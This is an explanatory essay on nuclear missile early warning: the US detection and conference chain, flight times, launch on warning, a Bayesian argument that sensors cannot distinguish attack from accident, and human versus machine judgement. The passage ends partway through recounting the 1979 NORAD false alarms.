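# Ambiguous missile launches and nuclear warning: accident, attack and the limits of machine judgement

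## How a missile launch becomes a warning

Nuclear early warning systems detect missile launches and report them to a country's leaders while there is still time to act. These systems consist of satellites, radars, computers and the staff who run them. They are the front end of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems through which a state warns, orders and controls its nuclear forces. Even a single launch can be hard to identify. When a single rocket appears to be climbing unannounced from the territory or home waters of a nuclear-armed state, an officer on shift has a few minutes to tell superiors what it is. It could be a test, a satellite launcher, a missile fired by mistake, the start of a war, or glare on a sensor.

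Missile launches are routine. Staff at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which receives data from the American warning satellites, typically count between six and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). In wartime, as in Ukraine or Iran, armies may fire hundreds in a day. Hayes works from an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and later released in part. Some procedures may have changed since, and the Space Force now runs nearly all the sensors through its own warning units (U.S. Space Force, 2022), but Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

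STRATCOM divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch, from background noise like aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens US interests. Notification means passing the result to command centres.

### The chain, minute by minute

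In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, sets out the American timetable for a missile from Russia, counting from launch. A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes, four to seven for an intercontinental missile, and then coasts to its target. The burn gives off a hot plume, which an infrared sensor on a satellite detects at about minute one. The satellite immediately relays the data to several command centres, including the Pentagon's war room, STRATCOM and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns both governments of air and missile attack.

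Successive readings form a track, from which computers calculate the launch point and the area where the missile could come down. Two satellites viewing the same plume from different angles locate the missile more accurately than one, and STRATCOM rates its satellite coverage of a region as fully working only where it has both views.

By minute four, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must decide whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. Medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president between minutes four and nine. Individual operators have less time to assess an alert. In the fictional scene that opens *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), a Space Force sergeant has under two minutes to evaluate and report one.

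A warning passes from the operator to the president through a series of conference calls, each with more senior people on the line. The Kathmandu-based Himal Magazine described the older American version. In a Missile Display Conference, the commanders of the centres that analyse the data compare their findings. If they judge the danger serious, they call a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. At that point fighters take off and bomber crews start their engines. A Missile Attack Conference adds the president. (STRATCOM's 2011 instruction uses different names, National Event and National Threat conferences.) The NORAD commander makes the formal assessment for North America. In practice, Blair notes, senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, and those who do only listen unless the president asks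 them something.

At minute 9 or 10, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and the civilian deaths each would cause. Ground radars detect the missile only between minutes 10 and 15, because it must first rise above their horizon. Their readings independently confirm the track and improve the prediction of where the warhead will land.

Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a launch with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. It helps because infrared detectors and radars fail for different reasons. Scientific American noted that odd reflections of sunlight can cause false detections in an infrared detector, and a flight of geese can do so in a radar, but the sunlight will not also produce a radar track. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes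 the American practice as a requirement that two sources confirm the incoming missile before the United States retaliates. An older account, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), allowed an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source.

On Blair's timetable, the president is already hearing the options when the radars have, at best, just detected the missile. So the rule provides a second-sensor check on the launch order, but the emergency call and the briefing can go ahead on infrared data alone.

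Richter and Tom doubt that China has an equivalent rule, though they are not highly confident. Chinese researchers are working on software that combines readings from many sensors into one assessment. This approach is faster and less affected by noise or failure in any single sensor. But an officer who sees only the combined assessment may not be able to tell whether two independent systems agreed.

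### What the machines do and what people do

Much of the chain already runs automatically. Satellites transmit without an order, and computers correlate the incoming messages, remove duplicates and calculate where the missile could land. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that militaries have used such automation in nuclear operations for decades. It consists largely of hand-written if-then rules, so it is dependable in predictable settings but often performs poorly in novel ones. The Space Force has also begun to commission machine-learning tools.

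People grade the confidence, run the conferences and take the decision. They also release the reports, at least in the regional branch of the system, which warns US forces abroad of shorter-range missiles. In peacetime an operator there must take two separate actions, for instance pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis the site commander may cut this to one, which saves a second or two but removes the check on slips when a mistaken report would do most harm. The operator then opens a voice conference and reads from a fixed script that gives the number of launches, the country they came from and the areas at risk. Staff at a central Missile Warning Center judge whether the data are real. If the data lines fail, sensor crews read out their findings over a voice circuit.

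*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing systems semi-automated because machines detect and track while operators interpret. This is accurate but may overstate how much interpreting remains by the time the report reaches the top decision-maker. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the decision-maker is left "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". A president on a conference call has no raw data to look at. The operator is best placed to doubt a reading, but has about two minutes to compare it with the sensor's settings.

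### Half an hour, ten minutes, five minutes

Blair's timetable assumes a flight of about half an hour. Submarines can fire from much closer, and estimates of their missiles' flight times vary with distance and trajectory. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives 15 minutes for a missile from a forward-deployed submarine. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, gives about ten minutes for one on a depressed (low, flat) trajectory, and Sankaran gives eight minutes as the minimum for any missile aimed at the United States.

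Missile flights between India and Pakistan are shorter still because the two countries share a border. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated a minimum of five minutes. Lewis gives about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen to reach New Delhi and under six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad. Himal's figure for India's Prithvi is three to five minutes.

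| Step | Russia to the US | Submarine close to the US | Between India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor detects the missile | 1 min | 1 min | under 2 min, by radar |
| Staff grade their confidence | by 4 min | by 4 min | takes up the rest of the flight |
| The leader hears of it | 4–9 min | 4–9 min | probably not before impact |
| The leader hears the options | 9–10 min | 9–10 min, near or after impact on the shortest flights | no time |
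| A second sensor type reports | 10–15 min | sooner, since the missile starts nearer the radars | at about the same time as the first |
| Last moment to order a launch before impact | about 17 min | probably none | none |
| The warhead lands | 27–30 min | 8–15 min | 3–7 min |

The submarine column is an extrapolation. It assumes American staff would work at the pace Blair gives for a missile launched from Russia, though they might well move faster. At that pace, the briefing on options would end at about the moment of impact if the missile's flight took ten minutes. Postol (2022), a physicist and critic of Russia's warning satellites, estimates that Russian leaders would get seven or eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine attack, a third to a quarter of what American leaders have.

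India and Pakistan would have almost no time to assess a warning of a missile launch. Scientific American reported that a radar India had bought from Israel could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave 190 seconds of a five-minute flight. American staff once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. Warning satellites would not help much, since Mian and colleagues found that they give roughly the same notice as radar. They concluded that the two countries could at best confirm that a signal was genuine. Nobody would have time to deliberate, so any response before impact would have to be predetermined and automatic. The calculation is more than 20 years old, but the distances have not changed, and Lewis too thinks it extremely unlikely that word of a launch would reach either prime minister before the missile hit.

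Cruise missiles, which fly under power through the atmosphere like small aircraft, fit this scheme badly. Their infrared signature is weak, so a satellite may give no first alert, and Blair expects stealthy ones fired from submarines off the American coast to reach their targets undetected. Flight times can also be short. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* says India's supersonic BrahMos would reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles would take ten to 15 minutes to reach India.

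### Launch on warning

Minutes matter this much because of launch on warning, the posture of firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. US documents call it "launch under attack". A government that planned to wait for the first explosion could use the missile's whole flight to assess an ambiguous track. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the United States wrote the option into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, out of concern that a Soviet first strike would destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. The president must decide by about minute 17, because warheads land at minute 27 at the earliest and the steps in between take time. Staff must authenticate the president and transmit the order, crews must verify it, and the missiles need about five minutes to leave their silos. "There is no time for debate," according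 to the opening statement at a 2017 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. China is building a similar capability. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, calls the Chinese posture "essentially launch-on-warning" and reports that its satellites can detect a missile in about 90 seconds, with an alert reaching a command centre in three to four minutes. Whether any state should keep the option is disputed.

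### Four questions inside one warning

A warning combines judgements about whether anything was launched, what it is, what it carries, where it is going and whether the launch was intended. Sensors provide better evidence for some of these judgements than for others.

The warning system is best at determining whether anything was launched. When infrared and radar readings agree, glare, geese or a faulty detector is an unlikely explanation. Agreement protects less well against a fault in the computers or communication lines that both sets of readings pass through.

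Identifying the object is harder. In October 1979 a radar station at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. STRATCOM now sorts missiles into formal classes and lists "event mistyping" among the errors it expects. A plume shows that an engine is burning and a radar track shows a path, but neither reveals whether the warhead is nuclear.

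A missile's destination becomes clearer as it flies. While the engine burns, the possible impact points form a wide fan, which narrows once the missile coasts. One March night during the Cold War, Soviet forces launched two missiles from the Kurile Islands, and the fan for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A declassified note at the National Security Archive records that the resulting conference closed after five minutes, when staff could see that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The staff had time to wait for that information, but five minutes is the whole flight time of a missile from Pakistan to New Delhi.

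Sensor data do not directly show whether anyone intended a launch. STRATCOM's list of what a notification should contain is "who, what, when, and where", which leaves out "why". It defines a missile threat as any missile event that could threaten North America and its coastal waters, US forces or allies. An accidental launch, meaning a real launch that no authorised person intended, meets that definition as fully as a deliberate one. Any judgement about intent therefore has to draw on other information. Sankaran describes NORAD as assessing the satellite and radar data in the light of current intelligence on the world situation, so the judgement depends partly on what officials already believed about the other side that day. For reasons of probability, another sensor reading does not remove that dependence.

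A "false alarm" should be defined broadly, as a warning of attack when no attack is under way, whether or not anything launched. This is because a missile launched by a technician's mistake can satisfy dual phenomenology, in which case every sensor reading is correct but the conclusion that the country is under attack is wrong.

### The two errors

A president who receives a warning has to act before knowing whether it is true. Falcone and colleagues identify four possible outcomes and say a government must avoid two of them: retaliating against an attack that is not happening, and failing to respond to a real one.

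Designers of warning systems can accept more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing an attack, or the reverse. STRATCOM's instruction treats the rate of mistaken reports as adjustable but never zero. For regional warning, where flights are short and the usual response is to take shelter or shoot the missile down, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. Reports of an attack on the United States itself must be "unambiguous". The instruction repeats that word often, and Hayes calls the assumption behind it "likely often misleading if not delusional". States may also differ in which error they fear more. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, which found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, an emphasis American military analysts did not share.

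A country that fails to respond to a real attack could lose its silo-based missiles, its bombers on the ground and perhaps the leaders who would order a response. According to a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, a president can always wait and gather more information, but in some circumstances not striking may leave the United States in a worse situation. A president who waits still has the American submarines, which on Blair's timetable begin to fire at minutes 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have landed.

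Retaliating against an attack that is not happening starts a nuclear war. A president who gives the order cannot cancel it after learning that the alarm was false, as Lewis writes in an account of the briefing that new presidents receive. According to Blair's figures, American missiles would leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. By minute 30 no warhead would have arrived, and everybody on the conference call would know that the warning was wrong. The American warheads would reach Russia between minutes 50 and 60.

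## Why a sensor report cannot settle intent

A missile track on a warning officer's screen has three possible explanations: another country has attacked, a real missile has been launched by accident, or nothing has launched and the sensors are wrong. Good sensors can show that a launch is real, but they cannot distinguish an attack from an accident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why.

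The rule starts from the prior probability, meaning how likely an event seemed before the evidence came in. It then multiplies the odds between two explanations by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Write D for the sensor data and P(attack | D) for the probability of an attack given those data. For attack against no launch, the rule reads:

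P(attack | D) / P(no launch | D) = [P(D | attack) / P(D | no launch)] × [P(attack) / P(no launch)]

A good sensor makes the first bracket large, because it usually reports a real missile and rarely reports one that isn't there. For attack against accident, the rule has the same form:

P(attack | D) / P(accident | D) = [P(D | attack) / P(D | accident)] × [P(attack) / P(accident)]

A missile launched because of a technician's mistake burns the same fuel and gives off the same plume as one launched on orders. If it follows the same path, it also produces the same radar track. The sensor data are then equally probable under attack and accident, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the two don't change. More precise sensors would not help, because they would still measure the same plume and track in both cases.

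A sensor report cannot settle intent, but this is easy to miss if one considers only two possibilities. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, by Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, applies Bayes' rule to "attack" and "no attack". An accidental launch then has to fall under "no attack", so a sensor that correctly detects one has given a false alarm. The false-alarm rate therefore can never drop below the rate of accidental launches, however good the equipment.

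### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack and an accidental launch each have a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day. Each sensor detects 99% of launches and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days, and the sensors fail independently. Each sensor that reports a launch then multiplies the odds of a launch by 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01). Two such reports from different sensors multiply the odds by 9,801, which raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to roughly one in a hundred.

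| Sensors that agree | Attack (calm day) | Accident (calm day) | No launch (calm day) | Attack (crisis day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 91% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 34% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

On the calm day, further sensors push the probability of attack towards 50% but never past it. By the fourth sensor, the officer can be nearly certain that a missile is in the air and still not know whether anyone meant to fire it. In general, the upper limit is P(attack) / [P(attack) + P(accident)], which does not depend on the sensors.

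In the crisis column, only the officials' starting estimate changes, to a one in a thousand chance of an attack that day. With the same readings from two sensors, the chance of an attack is now 91% instead of 1%.

That calculation kept the chance of an accident at one in a million, which is probably too low for a crisis, because forces on high alert have more opportunities to make a mistake. RAND, an American research organisation, treats the level of US-Russian tension as an underlying factor in its false-alarm scenarios, and notes the general assumption that the risk of nuclear use, "accidental or otherwise", is higher when relations break down into conflict. If the crisis raises the chance of an accident to one in a thousand as well, the probability of attack with two sensors is 48%, and the ceiling is back at 50%. The ceiling depends on the ratio between the two priors, so a crisis raises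 it only if the chance of an attack grows by a larger factor than the chance of an accident.

Assuming that sensors fail independently also makes them seem more reliable than they are. Suppose that on one quiet day in 100,000 a fault in a shared computer makes every sensor appear to report a launch. Then no number of agreeing sensors can raise the probability of attack on a calm day above about 8%, because the shared fault is ten times likelier than an attack. The assumed false-alarm rate of 1%, or three or four false alarms a year for each sensor, may also be too low. Between 1977 and 1983, American staff held from 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, according to the supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Staff resolved nearly all of them without going further, and held either zero or two Threat Assessment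 Conferences each year.

### Where the prior comes from

No one has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. Scouras writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range "from zero to certainty". Standley and colleagues use a count of wars between states since 1816 to estimate a chance of about 9% a year that someone will attack NATO, though they call their calculation simplistic. Nearly all the wars in their data were fought without nuclear weapons, so the figure is of little use for estimating the chance of a nuclear missile attack.

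Past false alarms don't settle the matter either. A paper from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the political scientist Scott Sagan on the "catch 22 of close calls", in which an alarm that ended without a launch may show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Chatham House (2022), a London research institute, notes that analysts disagree even about which incidents count as close calls.

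Officials have nonetheless had to build some prior probability of attack into the system, and during the Cold War they did so rather crudely. In a passage of *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that Barrett and colleagues quote, Blair says that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the current estimate of how likely the Soviet Union was to attack. Positive indications from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment. Blair pointed out that one faulty sensor during a tense week would therefore be enough to convince NORAD that an attack was under way.

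Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior, which shows the flaw in NORAD's rule. NORAD was right to consider the political situation, because a sensor reading cannot establish the probability of an attack without a prior. But it treated a general expectation of trouble as if it were a second detection of the missile. In the worked example, a crisis and one sensor give a 9% chance of attack, which is too low for high confidence. To reach 90% with one sensor, officials would have to believe beforehand that the chance of an attack that day was about 8%.

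A second rule made this worse. NORAD worried that saboteurs or jamming might knock out a sensor, so in a nuclear crisis it treated an unexplained outage as a positive indication of attack. Under the two rules together, NORAD could have reached high confidence in an attack because a sensor had failed, without detecting a single missile. The same suspicion of Moscow would have counted twice, once as intelligence and once as the reason for treating a breakdown as sabotage. Soviet and Russian practice was somewhat similar. In a crisis the satellites might play a smaller part in confirming an attack, and Russian doctrine allowed leaders to treat an attack on the warning system as the start of a first strike.

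The prior also moves in the other direction. When relations improve, both sides become readier to discount a warning, and Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, credits this with lowering the risk of a mistaken launch after the Cold War, even while Russia's warning system decayed. He expected the risk to "spike upwards" in a nuclear confrontation. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, put a number on a crisis of the older kind. Using NORAD's false-alarm data, and assuming both superpowers had adopted launch on warning, they concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. I would not lean on the exact figure, because

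 it depends on how staff would have handled an unresolved alarm under that policy, which no superpower crisis has tested. But the timing it points to is awkward: false alarms would be most persuasive in the weeks when leaders were least able to afford one.

### Evidence that bears on intent

Some facts about a launch help distinguish an attack from an accident, and the most useful is the number of missiles. In the calm-day example, with enough sensors to make the launch certain, attack and accident are equally likely. If half of all attacks would involve 200 missiles or more, and only one accident in 10,000 would, then a salvo of that size raises the probability of attack to 99.98%. If an accident nearly always involves one missile, and only one attack in 100 would open with one, then a single missile lowers the probability of attack to about 1%. A Soviet officer reasoned similarly in 1983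 when, according to SecurityWeek, he doubted that the United States would launch only a handful of missiles.

The "one attack in 100" is a guess about how another government would fight. Some attacks might well open with a single missile, perhaps to kill the leadership, disable electronics from high altitude, or demonstrate resolve. If a third of attacks would begin that way, the probability that a lone missile is an attack rises from 1% to 25%. Sensors can count the missiles, but inferring intent from that count requires assumptions about the adversary.

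Other clues have the same weakness:

- **Launch site.** A missile from a known test range is probably a test, and one from an operational silo field is more worrying. This assumes that the other side keeps the two apart, and an accident is also likeliest where the armed missiles are.
- **Target.** A track towards missile silos or a capital looks deliberate. But a missile fired by mistake flies to whatever target its guidance computer holds, so the track is good evidence of intent only if the other side stores harmless targets in peacetime.
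- **Prior notice.** Governments announce many tests in advance, and an announced launch is usually innocent. An attacker could announce a test as well, and an honest announcement may never reach the officer on duty.
- **Political situation.** This is the prior itself, and officials may have it wrong. Lewis, in *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb*, examines how rumour and propaganda could shape what policymakers believe in a crisis, and questions the comfortable idea that elites are immune.

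An attacker who knows how the defender reads these clues can exploit them. If a government is known to dismiss single missiles, opening with a single missile becomes more attractive. If half of all attacks now start that way, the probability of attack given a lone missile is 33%, so the clue loses value as the defender comes to rely on it. The attacker could also launch from a test range, announce a space launch beforehand, or telephone afterwards to apologise. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes a scenario in which an adversary persuades American operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. It also suggests that an enemy could contrive false alarms in advance, so that operators hesitate when the real attack comes. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* gives this worry some historical support, reporting that nearly all nations have achieved tactical surprise in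 war. It advises analysts to judge the probability of attack early rather than depend on last-minute intelligence collection.

But a single missile launched to imitate an accident destroys much less than 200 would, and it alerts the victim. The trick makes sense only against a country that one missile could cripple, or one that would do nothing while a second wave was on its way.

### When to act

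A probability of attack is not yet a decision. Let p be the probability of attack after everyone has considered all the evidence. Let F be the loss from acting on a false warning and M the loss from ignoring a true one. Acting carries an expected loss of (1 − p)F and holding back an expected loss of pM. Acting is better when (1 − p)F is smaller than pM, which gives the threshold:

p = F / (F + M)

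If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if acting on a false warning is nine times as bad as ignoring a true one, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. Standley and colleagues reach the same rule in the form of a likelihood-ratio test, with losses for acting and not acting on either side.

Combining the threshold with the ceiling from the worked example gives a stronger result. However many sensors agree, and with no other evidence about intent, launching can be the better choice only if

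P(attack) / P(accident) > F / M

If a mistaken nuclear launch is ten times as bad as a missed attack, a launch is justified only if attack was at least ten times as likely as accident before the first sensor report. On the calm day, when the odds were even, no amount of sensor data could justify a launch.

M is smaller than it may seem. Launching in response does not stop the warheads already on their way, so most of the damage from a real attack happens whatever the president decides. M covers only the damage that waiting adds, which is the loss of forces and leaders before they can respond. A country whose submarines can retaliate a day later loses little by waiting, so M approaches zero and the threshold approaches certainty. Schelling made this case in 1960 in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, calling for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". But submarines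 still need orders, and Blair argues that planning to ride out an attack would push governments to make their command systems harder to destroy.

The best argument against this reasoning is that it treats the chance of attack as fixed. An adversary who expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive has less reason to strike. Richard Garwin saw launch on warning as a way to strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive. If he was right, a low threshold for launching makes attacks less likely, which the formula leaves out. But forces that can survive an attack also deter one, without requiring anyone to decide in minutes, so the argument is strongest for countries without such forces.

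Different actions also have different thresholds. Waking the president does little harm if the warning is false, so even a small probability of attack justifies the call. An order to launch requires a much higher probability. Verbal labels obscure this difference. War on the Rocks describes a president's launch-under-attack option as available once sensors indicate "medium or high confidence" of a threat, but neither phrase corresponds to a stated probability. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, calls it subjective to classify any warning as ambiguous or unambiguous. People can also mistake high confidence that a missile is real, or a classifier's confidence score, for high confidence that the missile is an attack.

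False alarms also do harm if they lead people to ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* starts with the standard case, in which the best probability threshold for issuing a warning equals the cost of protection divided by the loss avoided. It then assumes that a smaller share of people heed warnings as false alarms increase. Under the simplest assumption, that this share equals the threshold, the best threshold for a cost-to-loss ratio of 10% rises from 10% to about 59%. A watch officer who has seen 200 harmless alerts this year may similarly be less likely to heed the next one.

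### Alert now or wait

The threshold formula assumes a single decision, but a warning officer can usually wait for more evidence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, by the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, treats the American nuclear warning system as a set of imperfect signals that can miss an attack or report a false one. It defines probability as a degree of belief, and identifies a main difficulty in that the probabilities may rest on thin evidence and so be "fuzzy". A rational decision-maker then has to consider both the probability of attack and how far to trust that number.

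Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, build a fuller model for an intelligence analyst who must choose between alerting a leader and waiting. The model works in repeated steps:

1. The analyst estimates the adversary's intentions and capabilities from background facts, such as a war that ended in an armistice without a peace treaty.
2. New signals arrive, and the analyst uses them to update the probability of each stage the crisis might have reached, allowing for how reliable each source is.
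3. From these probabilities the analyst projects when the crisis could turn into an attack, and of what kind.
4. The analyst then compares the cost of an alert, which the leader pays whether or not it is true, with the cost of warning too late for the planned response to work. If waiting looks better, the process starts again.

In the first step of this model, the analyst judges the adversary's intent, and that judgement shapes how the analyst expects the crisis to develop. No signal measures intent directly.

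Blum and Paté-Cornell test the model on the weeks before Pearl Harbor in December 1941. They find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which American analysts misread at the time. The probability of any particular attack was still low, but the consequences were so large that this kind of reasoning might have helped decision-makers. Missing signals could also be evidence of an accident. A lone missile looks less like the start of a war if the country that launched it has not dispersed its bombers, sent its submarines to sea or moved its leaders into shelters.

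The model also implies that waiting for new information is worthwhile only if the information could change the decision and arrives in time for the response. On the question of intent, a fifth sensor on the same missile could not change the decision, but watching for a second missile or telephoning the other capital could. There may be time for both with 17 minutes to decide, but there is no time for either with five.

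### People cannot see intent either

The argument so far applies whether a person or a computer reads the data. A general has no instrument for detecting intent, and the 50% ceiling applies equally to both. One might therefore object that the argument gives no reason to prefer people. Agahi writes that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of political and military context that AI systems may lack. But an engineer could supply that context by feeding a system intelligence reports, alert levels, test announcements and news. Such a system would apply Bayes' rule correctly and quickly, which frightened people do not. Blum and Paté-Cornell expect that a working version of their model would need software.

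The record of human judgement supports the objection. A second Chatham House analysis notes that psychological factors can affect how far operators trust a warning system and how willing they believe an adversary is to strike first. It says that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, is common in crises. In Bayesian terms, a person with this bias counts the prior twice by letting it distort their reading of the evidence, which is the same mistake NORAD built into its rules.

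A machine would not necessarily have good numbers to work with, even though the objection is right that people have no special access to the truth. No nuclear missile attacks are on record, so a developer cannot train a system on examples of them or check whether events it rates as 90% likely to be attacks are attacks 90% of the time. People would still have to supply the priors and the guesses about enemy behaviour. The software would turn these into a precise figure, and the officer who received it might not realise how much of it was guesswork. An adversary who learned the system's rules could also design an attack to fit them.

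The better argument for people is that they can use those minutes to question the source. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, observes that leaders can ask a human analyst how he reached a conclusion and challenge his logic and data, but may simply trust a computer that shows them a convincing map. A language model can now give reasons on request, although a fluent reason doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way. Questioning is mostly useful for checking whether the launch is real, since someone may discover that a sensor was under repair or that a test was running, and it is much less useful for judging intent.

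Calling the other side can provide evidence of intent, though an apology is not proof, because an attacker can lie. If nine in ten governments that had fired by mistake would admit it, and three in ten attackers would falsely claim a mistake, then such a claim triples the odds that the launch was an accident. The caller can also ask for things that are harder to fake, such as the missile's type and intended path, or an order that visibly stands other forces down. A machine could place the call, but a leader who has just launched a missile by accident will want to speak to someone with the authority to hold fire.

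People can also choose to wait when the procedure tells them not to. Tegmark argues that a computer in the Soviet officer's place in 1983 would have followed protocol and passed the alarm on. That depends on the protocol. A programmer could have written a rule to disregard small salvos, and no human would be needed to apply a rule against launching before impact. But the designers had not written such a rule, and a person supplied the reasoning they had left out. Tegmark adds that people have inhibitions about killing millions, which weaken when they delegate the decision to a machine. In terms of the threshold, those inhibitions keep F high. The same reluctance could also lead an officer to explain away a real attack, and a country can tolerate that error only if its forces would survive the attack.

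## Alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 and in the Soviet Union in 1983

Between October 1979 and September 1983, American and Soviet officers handled at least seven alarms in which their screens seemed to show missiles heading for their country. One came from a spent rocket falling out of orbit, one from test software, one from real Soviet training launches, three from a faulty chip in a communications device, and one probably from sunlight on clouds. The American cases are well documented because officials explained them in memos that are now public. For the Soviet case, historians depend heavily on what the duty officer said years later.

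### What the conference counts measure

Four American command posts watched for an attack: NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon's command centre, an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the silo-based missiles. When a sensor picked up something odd, duty officers at these posts held a conference call. After the alarms of June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gave the number of these calls over 18 months.

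| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

A routine conference meant that a sensor had picked up something physical that nobody took for a threatening launch, or that staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings. The top two rows add up to 3,850 conferences, about seven a day. Popular totals in the thousands consist almost entirely of these routine calls. The 78 and the 69 are better figures for alarms that staff had to take seriously, though they include real missiles that turned out to be heading elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues' range of 43 to 255 conferences a year probably counts these more serious calls, since 78 falls within it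 and 1,544 does not.

The table leaves out computer faults. All the routine conferences started with a sensor, but a computer or a communications line could also send a false message when no sensor had detected anything. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that this happened perhaps two or three times a year. They could only estimate, because nobody had kept records of such faults before June 1980.

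Official sources also disagree about the serious cases. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists a fifth Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, places the alarm below the threshold for one. GAO also attributes the March 1980 alarm to the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, although its list dates that radar's mistake to October 1979. The senators' count of four seems more reliable than GAO's five.

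### 3 October 1979: a spent rocket

The Mount Hebo radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference by telephone at 4 a.m. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had indicated the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. A single missile aimed at open water would have been an unlikely way to start a war.

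Odom thought that procedure required the Pentagon's duty officer to open a more urgent type of call, which would have put Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the line. Officers considered doing so. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

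### 9 November 1979: test data on live screens

Five weeks later NORAD's screens showed a mass attack of about 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the other command posts, and the Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a Threat Assessment Conference. NORAD alerted its interceptors and ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The flying command post from which a president would run a nuclear war also took off, without the president or the defence secretary. Underground launch crews for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

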